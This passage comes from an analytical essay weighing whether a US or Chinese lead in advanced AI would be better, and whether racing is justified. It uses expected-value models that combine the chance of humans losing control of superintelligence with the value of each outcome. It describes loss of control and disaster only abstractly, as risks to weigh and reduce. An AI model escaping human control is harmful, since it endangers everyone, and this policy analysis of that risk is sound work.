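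One-party rule would be expected to survive if the CCP won, while American democracy would be far from certain to survive a US victory. In the earlier example, an open society was worth 28 and a closed one 11.8. If a Chinese lead had a 5 percent chance of producing an open society, it would be worth 12.6. An American lead would be worth 19.9 if that chance were 50 percent and 15 if it were 20 percent. The American advantage shrinks as democracy becomes less likely to survive, and disappears if an open society is equally likely under either country's lead.

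That calculation also assumes all closed societies are equally bad. In OscarD's comments, Elias Au-Yeung suggested that an American-led future could vary more than a Chinese-led one, which might make the worst outcomes more likely. The CCP has known habits, but nobody knows what an American who had just overthrown the Constitution would want.

### How each country might share the wealth

If AI did nearly all the work, most people would depend on whatever its owners or the government gave them. The commenter sammyboiz told Tomás B. that this was a reason to prefer China, because American productivity gains had mostly made the rich richer while the CCP kept capitalists under control. Joseph Chu similarly thought a party that still calls itself communist might be more willing to share.

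The figures don't show that China is much more equal today:

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Inequality on the World Bank's Gini index (0 is perfect equality, 100 means one person has everything) | about 42 | about 36 |
| Share of wealth held by the richest tenth | about 70% | about 68% |
| Personal income tax as a share of GDP | about 8% (federal) | about 1% |

China's better score on the Gini index comes partly from how the World Bank measures inequality. The bank uses people's income in the United States but their spending in China, and spending is usually more equal than income. China's statistics office measures income and gets about 46 or 47.

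The United States redistributes income, though less than most rich countries do. Taxes and benefits reduce its income inequality by roughly a quarter. In 2021 a temporary payment to families with children helped cut child poverty to 5.2 percent, but Congress let the payment expire, and the rate rose to 12.4 percent the next year. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that a tax and spending law passed in July 2025 would cost the poorest tenth of households about $1,200 each per year and give the richest tenth about $13,600 each.

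Xi revived the slogan "common prosperity" in 2021, promising to reduce inequality. The technology companies Alibaba and Tencent each pledged about $15 billion to the cause. But the government soon shelved plans to extend a property tax, and Xi warned against a welfare system that supports lazy people. Many old people in the Chinese countryside rely on a state pension with a national minimum of 143 yuan (about $20) a month in 2025. The average American retiree gets about $2,000 a month from Social Security, roughly 100 times that minimum, while average income in the United States is only about six or seven times as high as in China.

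China has done far more for the poor through growth, roads, schools and jobs than through payments. That impressive record is less useful for predicting what happens when nobody needs a job. The CCP could take wealth from AI companies more easily than Washington could, since no court would stop it, but voters couldn't force it to share that wealth. OscarD worries that the Chinese state might neglect people who had become economically useless, although he thinks it would probably still provide for them. He would be more surprised if America let its people become very poor than if China did.

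Ending poverty could take only a small share of a much larger economy. The world economy produces about $14,000 per person a year. If AI made it ten times larger, a tenth of the output would be enough to give everyone $14,000. Another commenter on OscarD's essay therefore hoped that almost any ruler would be generous enough to end poverty. Forethought is more cautious about the generosity of the very rich. Billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a 5 percent return, but they give away only about $50 billion. The poor would have no way to make an unwilling ruler pay to end poverty.

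This evidence gives little reason to prefer either country on the distribution of wealth. China has a stronger official commitment to equality but a weaker welfare state than the United States, whose government has recently been cutting welfare.

### Whether universal values make a victor more intrusive

In another comment on Tomás B.'s post, Ben argued that American ideals could be dangerous because Americans think they are right for everyone. Ben imagined a Chinese AI that considered Confucian ideas good for people in China and didn't mind if foreigners had worse ones, as long as those foreigners didn't harm China. An American AI would see a lack of democracy anywhere as a problem to solve. Ben found American ideals more attractive but thought they were more likely to lead to one country ruling the world.

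Ben is right that a belief in universal values can justify intervention, as it did when the United States invaded Iraq. The usual reasons for restraint, such as cost and casualties, would matter much less to a country with overwhelming power. Someone who wanted only to be left alone might then be safer if the victor had no interest in how other people lived.

But a victor who is uninterested in foreigners may also not care about their welfare. Ben's imaginary Chinese AI would prefer other countries to stay too weak to threaten China, which could be a reason to keep them poor. Another commenter, robo, noted that Americans who want to change other countries often think they are offering them something good. "America First" was controversial among American intellectuals, whereas people robo met in China were puzzled that a country might have any other policy.

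Universal values can also restrain the country that holds them. If Americans believe everyone has a right to self-government, foreigners can accuse Washington of hypocrisy when it ignores that right, and many Americans will agree. Outsiders can't make that argument against a country that believes only its own interests count.

The contrast between the two governments is also weaker than Ben suggests. China tells other countries not to impose their values, but Mao supported revolutions abroad, and Xi now offers "Chinese wisdom" for solving the world's problems. The Trump administration has largely given up promoting democracy. Its National Security Strategy of December 2025 called for good relations with other countries without imposing democratic change on them. But a month later American forces seized Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in Caracas, and Trump said the United States would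 run the country for a time, which shows that a government can be highly intrusive without claiming to spread universal values.

### If you live in neither country

Nearly four in five people are neither American nor Chinese. Tomás B. asked what life would be like for a non-citizen under each system, and several arguments for an American lead are weaker for such a person.

Even if American elections survived a US victory, they would protect foreigners such as Kenyans and Brazilians only indirectly, because only Americans can vote in them. Foreigners abroad can't rely on the Constitution either, since the Supreme Court confirmed in 2020 that non-citizens outside American territory have no rights under it.

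In the forum discussion *About the US vs. China argument*, one person argued that the United States would share the benefits of AGI after Americans got them first, because new inventions cost almost nothing to copy and generosity would win friends. Another saw no good reason to think a US lead would be better for everyone. Recent policy supports the second view. In 2025 the Trump administration closed USAID, the main American aid agency, and cancelled most of its programmes. China has spent much less on aid than the United States did before the cuts, and mostly offers poorer countries loans. A later American government could restore the aid, but only if power could still change hands.

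OscarD's argument about moral debate concerns the whole world's future, so it gives people everywhere some reason to prefer an American lead. That reason is weaker for a Kenyan than for an American, because the debate that decides the future might include only Americans.

Foreigners also have a stronger reason to want neither country to gain lasting power over the rest. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) proposes that several countries develop superintelligence together, or that other democracies strengthen their position in the chip industry. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan already supply machines, materials and chips that American AI companies can't quickly replace. In return, they could ask for a share of the benefits and a guarantee of their independence. Forethought admits that such efforts might speed up an international arms race. The efforts would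 also have to succeed early, because a country with superintelligence might soon learn to make everything it now has to import.

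## Whether the comparison rests on cultural bias or a poor benchmark

Critics of the case for an American lead say that fear of a Chinese lead comes from cultural prejudice, and that the United States looks good only because people compare it with Chinese repression. Some add that AI companies spread the fear because they profit from it. People often treat these complaints as one, but any of them could be right even if the others are wrong, and each needs a different answer.

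### Judging a people instead of a government

Under Tomás B.'s post, the commenter O O wrote that Chinese culture was less sympathetic in general and that China had practically no concept of philanthropy or animal welfare. S M called this extraordinary and replied that Buddhists believed animals have feelings long before the idea was popular in the West, that Chinese people eat less meat than Americans, and that 14 percent of them are vegetarian, compared with 4.2 percent of Americans. O O conceded that the claim might be too strong, but pointed out that China has no specific animal welfare law and that people there may eat less meat because they are poorer. O O also could not find the 14 percent figure, only one of 5 percent, which is close to the American share.

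O O's first claim generalized about how more than a billion people think, so a single Buddhist monastery is enough of a counterexample to refute it. O O's later claim, about laws, is much narrower and easier to check. China lacks a general national law against cruelty to animals, although Shenzhen banned eating dogs and cats in 2020. But the main American animal welfare law doesn't cover animals raised for food, which are the vast majority. S M cites an old religious doctrine, which is a poor guide to how people treat animals now. OscarD suggests that people may start to care about animals only once their society has been rich for long enough. If so, attitudes to animals in the two countries may become more alike as China gets richer.

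The claim about philanthropy is supported by better figures. OscarD cites a ranking of 24 large countries in which China came last for charitable giving, at 0.03 percent of GDP, compared with 1.44 percent in the United States, but he gives it little weight. In the comments, Joseph Chu described asking Chinese people to donate to a malaria charity and usually hearing that this was the local government's job. The ranking therefore partly measures whether a society relies on charities, families or the state to help people. Scandals involving the Red Cross have also made people in China wary of giving.

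People can also be biased in choosing whom to compare. JenniferRM, another commenter under Tomás B.'s post, argued that Trump's election was poor evidence about the decency of ordinary Americans, because a better voting system would have produced a different president. Afterimage pointed out that JenniferRM was judging America by its people and China by its leaders. JenniferRM replied that this was reasonable because Americans have a culture of law and free conscience that restrains even Trump's most loyal staff, whereas an unelected party rules China and has taught people for about 76 years to submit to power. JenniferRM added that Chinese people are capable of governing themselves, as Taiwan shows.

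This defence is half right, because citizens' values matter more in a country where citizens can remove their leaders. But the important evidence is whether they can still do so, and how kind they are tells us little about that. JenniferRM also described Chinese history as thousands of years of peasants submitting to whoever had killed the most rivals. Mitchell Porter replied that Chinese tradition had its own theory of justified revolt, in which an oppressive ruler lost the "mandate of heaven".

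Some arguments for an American lead are circular. Tenoke wrote that Western AI was more likely to be democratic and to respect humanity's values. This sounded to martinkunev like saying that Western AI is better because it is more likely to have Western values. Tenoke then explained that more people would probably like their lives under Western AI and have roughly equal rights. This is a much better claim because it could turn out to be false.

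### What scholars say about racism and the AI race

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who study the risks of AI, warned in 2018 that talk of an AI race can do harm even if there isn't one. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019) takes up their warning and argues that the idea of a race makes people less likely to take precautions or cooperate with researchers elsewhere. It blames the habit of dividing the world into an in-group and an out-group. The idea was spreading quickly by then, with Google results for "AI arms race" rising from fewer than 300 before 2016 to more than 50,000 by 2018.

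*Yellow Techno-Peril*, a peer-reviewed paper in the journal Big Data & Society, argues that racism runs through much of this talk. The title refers to the "Yellow Peril", an old Western fear that East Asians would overrun Europe and America. Scholars use a related term, techno-orientalism, for the stereotype of Asians as brilliant with machines but also robotic, devious and cruel. According to the paper, American coverage of the AI race revives these stereotypes and often presents the race as a clash between two civilisations, an idea the political scientist Samuel Huntington made famous in 1993. This framing attributes the rivalry to supposed differences between peoples, which governments can't negotiate away as they can a dispute over trade or weapons.

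The paper compares the present with the 1980s, when many Americans feared that Japanese carmakers would destroy the US car industry. In 1982 two white men in Detroit, one of them a car company worker, got into a fight with Vincent Chin, a Chinese American, and then beat him to death. A witness heard one of the men blame people like Chin for lost jobs during the fight. The paper's modern parallel is the China Initiative, a Justice Department campaign against Chinese spying that ran from 2018 to 2022 and cast suspicion on many researchers of Chinese descent. Prosecutors charged Gang Chen, an engineer at MIT, in January 2021 and dropped the case a year later.

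These cases show that hostility towards a foreign rival can hurt people who have nothing to do with its government, but they are weaker evidence about why Americans fear a Chinese lead. The paper analyses the language of relevant articles picked from news alerts in 2022 and 2023. This method can show that racist ideas appear in the coverage, but not how common they are or whether the fear would disappear without them. The paper also deliberately leaves out how China uses AI, so it can't establish whether the fear is justified.

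Two earlier rivalries help separate racism from politics. Americans feared Japan in the 1980s even though it was a democracy and an ally. They feared the Soviet Union even more, for 40 years, and most of its leaders were white. So neither dictatorship nor racism can fully explain such fears. Prejudice and real differences between governments can both make people fear a rival, and often both are present.

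### The reply from institutions

The serious case against a Chinese lead is about institutions rather than Chinese culture, and that is the best reply to the charge of cultural bias. Erich Grunewald's answer to Tomás B. was about voters, judges, a free press and independent charities. These aren't unique to one people, and Taiwan has them while sharing much of China's heritage. The same argument would also count against the United States if it lost those institutions.

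Bias can still affect how people judge institutions. Someone might judge American courts by what the Constitution promises and Chinese courts by what they do. They might also blame an American abuse on one bad president but a similar Chinese abuse on the political system. That is sometimes fair, because a court or an election does end the American abuse, but whether this happened needs to be checked in each case.

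Familiarity can also bias the comparison. Most English-speaking readers know ordinary American life from films, friends and travel, but know very little about ordinary Chinese life. They may therefore see Americans as people with a flawed government, and Chinese people only as their government's victims or servants. Chinese readers can make the opposite mistake, and censorship makes it harder for them to notice. Someone who knows only one country well should be less confident about the comparison, but has no reason to doubt well-documented facts about the other.

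### China as the yardstick

The American government is less repressive than the Chinese state, and some people judge an American lead acceptable for that reason alone. But passing such an easy benchmark doesn't show that a country is fit to control the most powerful technology in the world. On Freedom House's 100-point scale, the American score could fall by another 71 points and still be higher than China's. Russia, which scored 12 in 2025, would also pass.

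The benchmark also covers only what a government does to people under its own rule, which is where China compares worst. It excludes American wars and the surveillance of foreigners. When Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its AI for mass domestic surveillance, a Russian emigrant on LessWrong, cousin_it, objected that foreigners shouldn't be under surveillance either. Several Americans, some of whom worked at AI companies, answered that cousin_it should be more willing to accept US surveillance.

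The way people define "freedom" can bias the comparison. When a reader asked Tomás B. whether he was freer than the average Chinese citizen, he wasn't sure, because he didn't know how to weigh free speech against low crime, competent local government and certain economic freedoms. He suspected that the Western idea of freedom leaves out many ways in which Western governments restrict people. His own country has strict laws against hate speech. The two systems still aren't equally free, since a ban on opposition parties restricts people much more than a law against hate speech. But his suspicion is a good reason to specify which freedoms are at stake.

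The benchmark's most serious fault is that people who ask only whether the United States is better than China forget other possibilities, such as a world in which neither dominates. The AI Now Institute's *China in Global Tech Discourse* criticises talk of a US-China "values war" because it implies that the rest of the world has no values of its own. People can also overlook the possibility that both countries slow down. When DMMF asked on the EA Forum for the arguments behind the common assumption that China would race ahead if American companies held back, one person replied that this was "not at all obvious".

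Defenders of the comparison can answer that people sometimes face only two options. If a close race is already under way and no agreement is in sight, an official deciding whether to allow chip sales to China has to ask which country's lead would be worse. Refusing to compare the two governments doesn't make either one better. Choosing the less dangerous of two bad options is also reasonable, as long as nobody calls it good.

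American faults don't cancel Chinese ones either. Another commenter, wenxin, answered accusations about the Uyghurs by listing American crimes, including the killing of Native Americans and spying on allied leaders. That list is relevant to a claim that the United States has always respected human rights, but not to whether China detained large numbers of Uyghurs. Wenxin also treats "the entire West" as a single character, the same mistake O O made about China.

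### Who gains from the race story

AI companies and investors have been warning Washington about China for almost a decade, usually while asking for something. Transformer collected these and other examples:

| Who | The warning | What they wanted or gained |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2017 | China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" | Billions of dollars in government funding |
| Facebook, 2018 | Restricting innovation in areas such as face recognition would put America behind | Less regulation after a privacy scandal |
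| Palantir and Scale AI, around 2019–2022 | The Pentagon had to adopt AI faster than China | Military contracts worth up to $10 billion for Palantir and $249 million for Scale |
| Andreessen Horowitz, an investment firm, 2024 | A Californian bill would "let China take the lead on AI" | No compulsory safety tests |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Chinese authoritarian AI might prevail | Faster building of data centres, government customers and looser copyright rules |

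An American official who looked into the 2017 claim decided that it was just a sales pitch. OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its 2025 policy proposals to the Trump administration, at least once in each. Leopold Aschenbrenner started an investment fund soon after publishing his warning about China, and it now reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion, mostly in energy, chips and data centres.

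Politicians of both parties accept the story that America has to beat China. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes the Republican senator Ted Cruz and the Democrat Maria Cantwell both saying so at the same hearing. Sam Altman told them he wanted "sensible regulation that does not slow us down". The argument is still popular. Rendall and colleagues quote Mark Zuckerberg calling in August 2026 for measures to speed up American innovation and slow down rivals. According to Semafor's *China becomes a scapegoat for US data center backlash*, a group backed by technology leaders has paid influencers to present China as a technological threat. Some people also blame Chinese propaganda for local opposition to data centres, which experts told Semafor was far-fetched.

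The argument that China is a reason not to regulate American companies is suspiciously flexible. In 2018 Zuckerberg used looser Chinese regulation to make it. But *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of congressional hearings in 2023 and 2024, quotes the head of an AI company who warned Congress against copying China's rules because they were too heavy. If both loose and strict Chinese rules are reasons for America to deregulate, then the argument doesn't depend on what China's rules actually are.

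Companies with different interests also draw opposite conclusions from the race. Anthropic wants to keep advanced chips away from China. Nvidia, which sells them, says America wins by sharing its technology with the world. We therefore can't work out what America should do just from the idea that it must win.

Transformer accepts that some of these people sincerely believe what they say. Some have also accepted costs. In September 2025 Anthropic stopped serving Chinese-controlled companies, and an executive told the Financial Times that this would cost it hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue. Transformer also discloses its own interest. Its main funder, Coefficient Giving, a foundation concerned with global catastrophic risks, has close links to Anthropic and funded some of the research institutes that shaped the Biden administration's China policy.

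### Why a motive doesn't refute an argument

Someone can profit from a true claim, as a fire alarm company does when it says that fires kill people. But a financial motive changes how much we learn from hearing the person say it.

Suppose you think there is a 50 percent chance that a Chinese lead would be disastrous. A disinterested expert would warn you 80 percent of the time if this were true and 20 percent of the time if it were false. The expert's warning should raise your estimate to 80 percent. A company that profits from the fear might warn you 95 percent of the time if it were true and 80 percent of the time if it were false. Its warning should raise your estimate only to about 54 percent.

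The company's warning is nearly worthless as testimony, but it isn't evidence that China is harmless. The company's motive doesn't affect the strength of evidence that anyone can check, such as the UN's findings about Xinjiang, even when an AI company quotes it.

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes an argument that the race with China began as a fiction and largely remains one, and that the real race to AGI is mostly between American companies. Chinese policy provides evidence for this. According to Transformer, China's main national plan for AI, the AI+ Initiative, doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence. In the five-year plan it released in March 2026, China promises only to "explore development paths" for general AI. Beijing has also made no concerted effort to pool the country's compute, which a state project to build AGI would probably require. But several heads of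 Chinese AI companies say they want to build AGI, and the government could change its plans.

If China isn't racing, a Chinese lead is less likely, but it could still be terrible. As *Yellow Techno-Peril* notes, the United States built up its nuclear weapons partly because it wrongly believed that first the Nazis and then the Soviets were ahead. Yet Americans were right to dread what Hitler would do with a bomb, even though they overestimated how close he was to having one.

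### How people pick the measure that suits them

In a LessWrong discussion about whether China is aggressive, cousin_it proposed judging countries by two numbers that are hard to manipulate: how many people a government represses at home and how many it kills in foreign wars. For repression, cousin_it used the share of people in prison. That share had been very high in Stalin's Soviet Union, Nazi Germany and Mao's China, but in today's China it was about a fifth of the American rate. cousin_it concluded that China was "not obviously worse" than the United States.

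Another commenter asked whether this meant that Chinese people outside prison weren't repressed, and suggested other measures of repression, such as the share of foreign websites that people can open, the share of films that censors must approve, limits on moving money abroad and controls on where people may live. Someone else proposed counting legal opposition parties. A few days later, cousin_it agreed that the prison rate was a weaker signal than it had first seemed, unless it was extremely high.

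One reason to doubt the comparison is that American prison statistics are fairly reliable while China's may be fictitious, as Reason's *Are U.S. Incarceration Policies Worse Than China's?* warned years ago. But even perfect statistics would have misled cousin_it, because a national average can almost hide a government's persecution of a small minority. If China held a million people in the Xinjiang camps at once, its national rate would rise by only about 70 prisoners per 100,000 people, from about 120 to 190, compared with about 540 in the US. If nearly all of those prisoners came from the 12 million Uyghurs, the rate among Uyghurs would be more than 8,000 per 100,000.

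A defender of the United States can play the same game by dividing the prison rate by the murder rate, on the grounds that a violent country needs more prisons:

| | Prisoners per 100,000 people | Murders per 100,000 people | Prisoners per murder |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 541 | 5.8 | 94 |
| China | 119 | 0.5 | 237 |
| Norway | 55 | 0.7 | 76 |

This measure is no fairer than cousin_it's, because most prisoners in any country are not murderers and a government scores better if it fails to prevent murders. Yet it leads to the opposite conclusion. China looks two and a half times as harsh as the United States, which looks almost like Norway.

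With enough measures to choose from, anyone can find a favourable one. If two countries were equally good and each of ten unrelated measures were equally likely to favour either, the chance that at least one favoured a given country would be 99.9 percent. Combining many measures helps only if people don't choose them for their results. Freedom House's choice of questions, for example, reflects the view that political rights and civil liberties matter most. Those questions are good for judging repression but poor for judging which country will share wealth or avoid wars.

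### World opinion

Polls can show whether people outside the United States share the belief that a US lead would be better. In 2025 Gallup asked people in more than 130 countries whether they approved of the leadership of China and of the United States. Median approval across countries was 36 percent for China and 31 percent for the United States, whose rating was down from 39 percent the year before. For both countries, more people disapproved than approved.

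On AI itself, the United States did better. In the spring of 2025 the Pew Research Center, another American polling organisation, asked people in 25 countries whom they trusted to regulate AI effectively. The median share across countries was 37 percent for the United States, 27 percent for China and 53 percent for the European Union, which a comparison between the United States and China leaves out.

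The two polls asked different questions, and Pew's list contained many rich countries and American allies, while Gallup's covered most of the world. Each country also counts equally in a median of countries, so Kenya has as much weight as India, which has about 25 times as many people. And someone can dislike Trump's foreign policy and still prefer American rules for AI.

Neither poll shows which lead would be better. Few of the people who answered have lived in either country or thought much about AGI, and their opinions depend on the news they see. Approval of the United States fell when the president changed, so the fall probably had more to do with the people in office than with American institutions. The polls do refute the claim that most of the world wants the United States to win, though they don't show that it wants China to win instead.

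### Checks to run on an argument

A reader can test an argument for bias by swapping the countries' names. Ted Cruz, for example, has claimed that AI will be a tool for global surveillance if China wins. If "the United States" replaces "China", some readers will find the claim absurd and others will remember the US surveillance that Edward Snowden revealed. Either reaction is useful if it leads to a fact that distinguishes the countries. "China has no independent courts" passes the test because the same sentence about the United States is false. A claim like "Their people care less about others" fails, since people on either side could say it with the same lack of evidence.

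It also helps to choose the measures before looking up the figures, as CAISI did with the benchmarks in its test of DeepSeek. A written plan can cover what matters, how to measure it and over which years, and include a measure on which your preferred country will probably do badly. An American might include deaths in foreign wars, and a supporter of China the number of people detained without trial. Deciding in advance what result would change your mind also helps, as does reporting every measure, including the embarrassing ones.

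The last check is to judge as a citizen of a third country, preferably with several countries in mind. Some Filipino fishermen have faced Chinese water cannons, while some Iraqi families have lived through an American invasion. Even OscarD isn't quite neutral, since he is Australian and Australia is an American ally. If an argument for an American lead convinces only Americans and their allies, it may really be about who would benefit. A stronger argument would also give a Kenyan or a Brazilian a reason to care which country leads, and would seem sound even to someone who wants neither to lead.

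## Adding up the parts, and whether the result justifies racing

People who fear a Chinese lead and people who fear losing control of AI often talk past each other, because each group leaves out the other's main risk. A simple formula can combine the two:

expected value of a lead = (1 − chance of losing control) × value of the controlled outcome

The controlled outcome is the future we would get, on average, if people kept control of the AI. On the scale used here, 1 is about as good as the future could be and 0 is as bad as losing control completely, which might kill everyone. All the numbers below are illustrative.

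### How the risk of losing control changes the comparison

Suppose the controlled outcome is worth 0.8 under a US lead and 0.5 under a Chinese one. The 0.8 already allows for the possibility that an American president or chief executive ends up ruling alone. If both countries have a 20 percent chance of losing control, the scores are

US lead: 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64

Chinese lead: 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40

If both have a 70 percent chance of losing control, the scores fall to 0.24 and 0.15. The US lead is still 1.6 times as good, but the gap between the scores has shrunk from 0.24 to 0.09. Someone who thinks people will probably lose control therefore has much less to gain from changing who leads than from making AI safer.

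The two countries may also differ in how careful they are. If China has a 30 percent chance of losing control, a Chinese lead scores 0.35. A US lead is then better as long as the US chance of losing control stays below about 56 percent. With these values, a US lead could be much more likely to end in loss of control than a Chinese one and still be preferable. For someone in a third country who values a controlled US outcome at 0.6 and a controlled Chinese outcome at 0.5, the limit is about 42 percent.

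The formula best fits a lead that brings a decisive advantage. If the advantage is gradual, other countries can resist the leader, so the two controlled outcomes are closer in value. The formula also leaves out contained accidents and futures in which neither country leads.

### When racing pays

Even if a US lead would be better, it doesn't follow that the United States should race for one. Mateusz, who studied the question at the research group Convergence Analysis, splits the case for racing into four claims: that AI could in principle give a superpower a decisive advantage, that it would be good if the United States had that advantage, that the United States could get it soon enough to justify the effort, and that trying to get it is the best policy even after rivals react. The comparison in the last few sections bears mostly on the second claim. A race could leave the United States stronger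 than China but worse off than if nobody had raced.

Racing here means pushing American labs to build more powerful AI faster than they otherwise would. Suppose this cuts the chance of a Chinese lead from 10 to 5 percent, but raises the chance of losing control from 20 to 25 percent, whoever leads:

without racing: 0.8 × (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.5) = 0.616

with racing: 0.75 × (0.95 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 0.5) ≈ 0.589

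Racing makes the better country more likely to lead, but this improves the average controlled outcome only from 0.77 to 0.785, which is too little to make up for the added danger. The largest extra risk worth accepting is

chance of keeping control without racing × fall in the chance of a Chinese lead × difference in value ÷ average controlled outcome with racing

or 0.8 × 0.05 × 0.3 ÷ 0.785, which is about 1.5 percentage points.

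Other assumptions make racing look better. In each row below, racing still raises the chance of losing control from 20 to 25 percent, and the controlled outcome of a US lead is still worth 0.8:

| Assumption | Chance of a Chinese lead, without and with racing | Value of a controlled Chinese lead | Score without racing | Score with racing | Extra risk worth accepting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 10% → 5% | 0.5 | 0.616 | 0.589 | 1.5 points |
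| A Chinese lead is as bad as losing control | 10% → 5% | 0 | 0.576 | 0.570 | 4.2 points |
| A Chinese lead is much worse than losing control | 10% → 5% | −0.8 | 0.512 | 0.540 | 8.9 points |
| China is likely to lead unless America races | 50% → 10% | 0.5 | 0.520 | 0.578 | 12.5 points |

Racing isn't justified even if a Chinese lead is worth nothing, because cutting the chance of that unlikely outcome by five points doesn't make up for raising the chance of losing everything by five points. Racing is justified if permanent CCP rule would be worse than human extinction, as someone who expects torture on a vast scale might believe. It is also justified, even on a much milder view of the CCP, if China would have an even chance of leading unless the US raced.

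So how much racing changes the chance of a Chinese lead matters at least as much as how bad the CCP is. If American labs keep going and chip controls hold, China is unlikely to build the best models in the next two years or so, which makes the present situation closer to the original example than to the last row. A long American slowdown that China didn't join could be more like the last row. Someone can therefore consistently oppose both speeding up and having the US stop alone for a year.

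Racing might not reduce the chance of a Chinese lead. In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended that Congress fund a programme like the Manhattan Project to get AGI. The journalist Garrison Lovely pointed out that the commission cited no evidence that China was seeking AGI to gain a decisive advantage. Mateusz warns that such a programme could start the race it was meant to win. If China responded strongly enough to keep its chance of leading at 10 percent, the score with racing would fall to about 0.578.

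### The Manhattan trap

Katzke and Futerman argue that racing is self-defeating even on its supporters' assumptions. They accept that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this. To win, the United States would then have to avoid three dangers: an attack by a rival that foresaw this advantage, loss of control over the superintelligence, and the collapse of American democracy once a few people commanded such a weapon.

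If one side does gain a decisive advantage, loss of control is more likely, because only extremely fast progress would put a superintelligence far enough ahead of both the other side's AI and its army. Methods of control that worked on one system might then fail on the next. A race also tempts governments to move researchers from safety work to making AI more powerful.

If these conditions raised the chance of losing control to 70 percent even without a race, the race in the original example would be justified only if it added less than about 0.6 percentage points of risk.

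This argument works best against people who expect a sudden leap in AI ability, and much less well against those who want the United States to stay ahead for ordinary economic and military reasons. Katzke and Futerman themselves distinguish keeping a general technological advantage from racing to superintelligence. They also concede that a country could pull away gradually, but think this is less likely because rivals would notice and either intervene or copy what it was doing.

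### What the winner does next

In *'Winning' AI Arms Races*, the essayist Gwern asks supporters of racing what the United States would do after getting AGI a year before China. Beijing would know that AGI was possible and have some idea how to build it, so it would start a crash programme. Washington could hack or bomb Chinese AI projects, license AGI to China in exchange for peace, or enjoy a year of rapid growth while China caught up. Gwern wants supporters to choose one of these and explain why a real government would carry it out. He doesn't accept "ask the AGI for a plan" as an answer, because the AGI might only suggest things that nobody was willing to do.

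He compares this with the atomic bomb. The United States kept working on the bomb even after it was clear that neither Germany nor Japan had a serious rival project. Once the Americans had shown that it worked, the Soviet Union was bound to want one. The mathematician John von Neumann favoured attacking the Soviet Union first, which might have preserved the American monopoly, but the United States was never going to do that.

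Some supporters of racing have partly explained how they would use a lead. Leopold Aschenbrenner would use it to offer China a deal, and Dario Amodei would use it to build a dominant coalition of democracies. Mateusz finds that most others don't say what should happen after getting ahead. He also doubts that being much stronger is enough, since the United States was far stronger than its enemies in Vietnam and Afghanistan and still failed to achieve its aims. If a lead weren't decisive, the race could end in a stand-off like the Cold War, with better weapons on both sides.

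Gwern's question also affects the numbers, because the gap of 0.3 between the two controlled outcomes assumes that the first country to get ahead shapes the future permanently. If rivals usually caught up and this halved the gap, racing in the original example would stop being worthwhile once it added more than about 0.8 points of risk.

### What a larger lead does to safety

Anthropic replies that the size of the lead matters. It argues that in a close race, companies would feel pressure to release models without proper precautions, and governments would hesitate to regulate them. It says a lead of 12 to 24 months would relieve that pressure and give the United States more influence over AI safety in China. On this view, getting further ahead reduces the chance of losing control. If a policy cut the chance of a Chinese lead from 10 to 5 percent and the chance of losing control from 20 to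 15 percent, the score would rise from 0.616 to 0.667.

A well-known model of AI races partly supports this. In *Racing to the precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman imagine teams that each choose a level of precaution from 0 to 1. That level is also the chance that a team's AI will be safe if the team wins. But precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest ability minus precautions wins.

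The teams differ in ability but share the same level of "enmity", which measures how much they mind losing. At 0, a team doesn't care who wins as long as the AI is safe. At 1, it considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster. With two teams that know each other's abilities, the chance that the winner's AI is safe is

lead in ability ÷ enmity

up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the chance is 40 percent. Doubling the lead raises it to 80 percent, because the leader can take more precautions without being overtaken. Doubling the enmity to 1 lowers it to 20 percent, because the team behind is willing to take greater risks to avoid losing, and the leader has to cut its own precautions to stay in front.

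This result supports both Anthropic and its critics. A larger lead makes the winner's AI more likely to be safe, but so does less fear of the other side. If each side valued its own safe victory at 0.8 and its rival's at 0.5, its enmity would be the difference, 0.3, divided by 0.8, or 0.375. With a lead of 0.2, the winner's AI would be safe 53 percent of the time. If both sides came to believe that losing was as bad as extinction, this would fall to 20 percent with no change in the technology. Exaggerating how bad a Chinese lead would be could therefore make the race more dangerous.

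The model is very simple. It has one finish line, nobody can steal the leader's work, and no government can impose rules. It also treats each team as a single decision-maker, which matters a lot for Anthropic's argument because the closest rival of a leading American lab is another American lab. Even if China were two years behind, Anthropic might be afraid to slow down for six months because OpenAI or Google would overtake it.

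A national lead therefore provides time for safety only if the leading American companies agree to use it that way or the government makes them. Anthropic may be right that governments find it easier to regulate when they are well ahead. But American models already lead by several months, and in September 2026 President Trump still cited fear of losing that lead as a reason not to restrain AI. He argued that winning would itself help deal with the risks, according to ABC11's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). He accepted that some regulation was necessary but proposed none.

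### Slowing China down instead of speeding up

"Beating China" can mean speeding up American labs, through faster data centre construction and looser safety rules, or slowing down Chinese labs, through export controls and blocks on distillation. According to Semafor, Amodei wants democracies to outpace autocracies while being careful, and sees chip controls as one way to do both.

If export controls cut the chance of a Chinese lead from 10 to 5 percent without making American labs less careful, the score would rise from 0.616 to 0.628. If the labs also used the extra time for safety work and cut the chance of losing control to 18 percent, the score would reach 0.644. On these numbers, slowing China down is better than speeding up American labs.

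There is still room to tighten the controls. Anthropic notes that prosecutors charged three people, including a co-founder of the computer maker Supermicro, with diverting $2.5 billion of servers to China. It also cites an estimate that stricter controls would give the United States about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 to restrict China's use of American chips in foreign data centres, but as of May the Senate had not passed the bill. The Commerce Department tightened its own rules on such use in November.

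But the simple calculation leaves out that export controls encourage China to build its own chip industry and give it less to lose from a war over Taiwan. The gain in the example is so small that raising the chance of a war as bad as losing control by 2 percentage points would cancel it. If the controls instead cut the chance of a Chinese lead from 50 to 10 percent, they would be worth having unless they raised the chance of such a war by more than about 15 percentage points.

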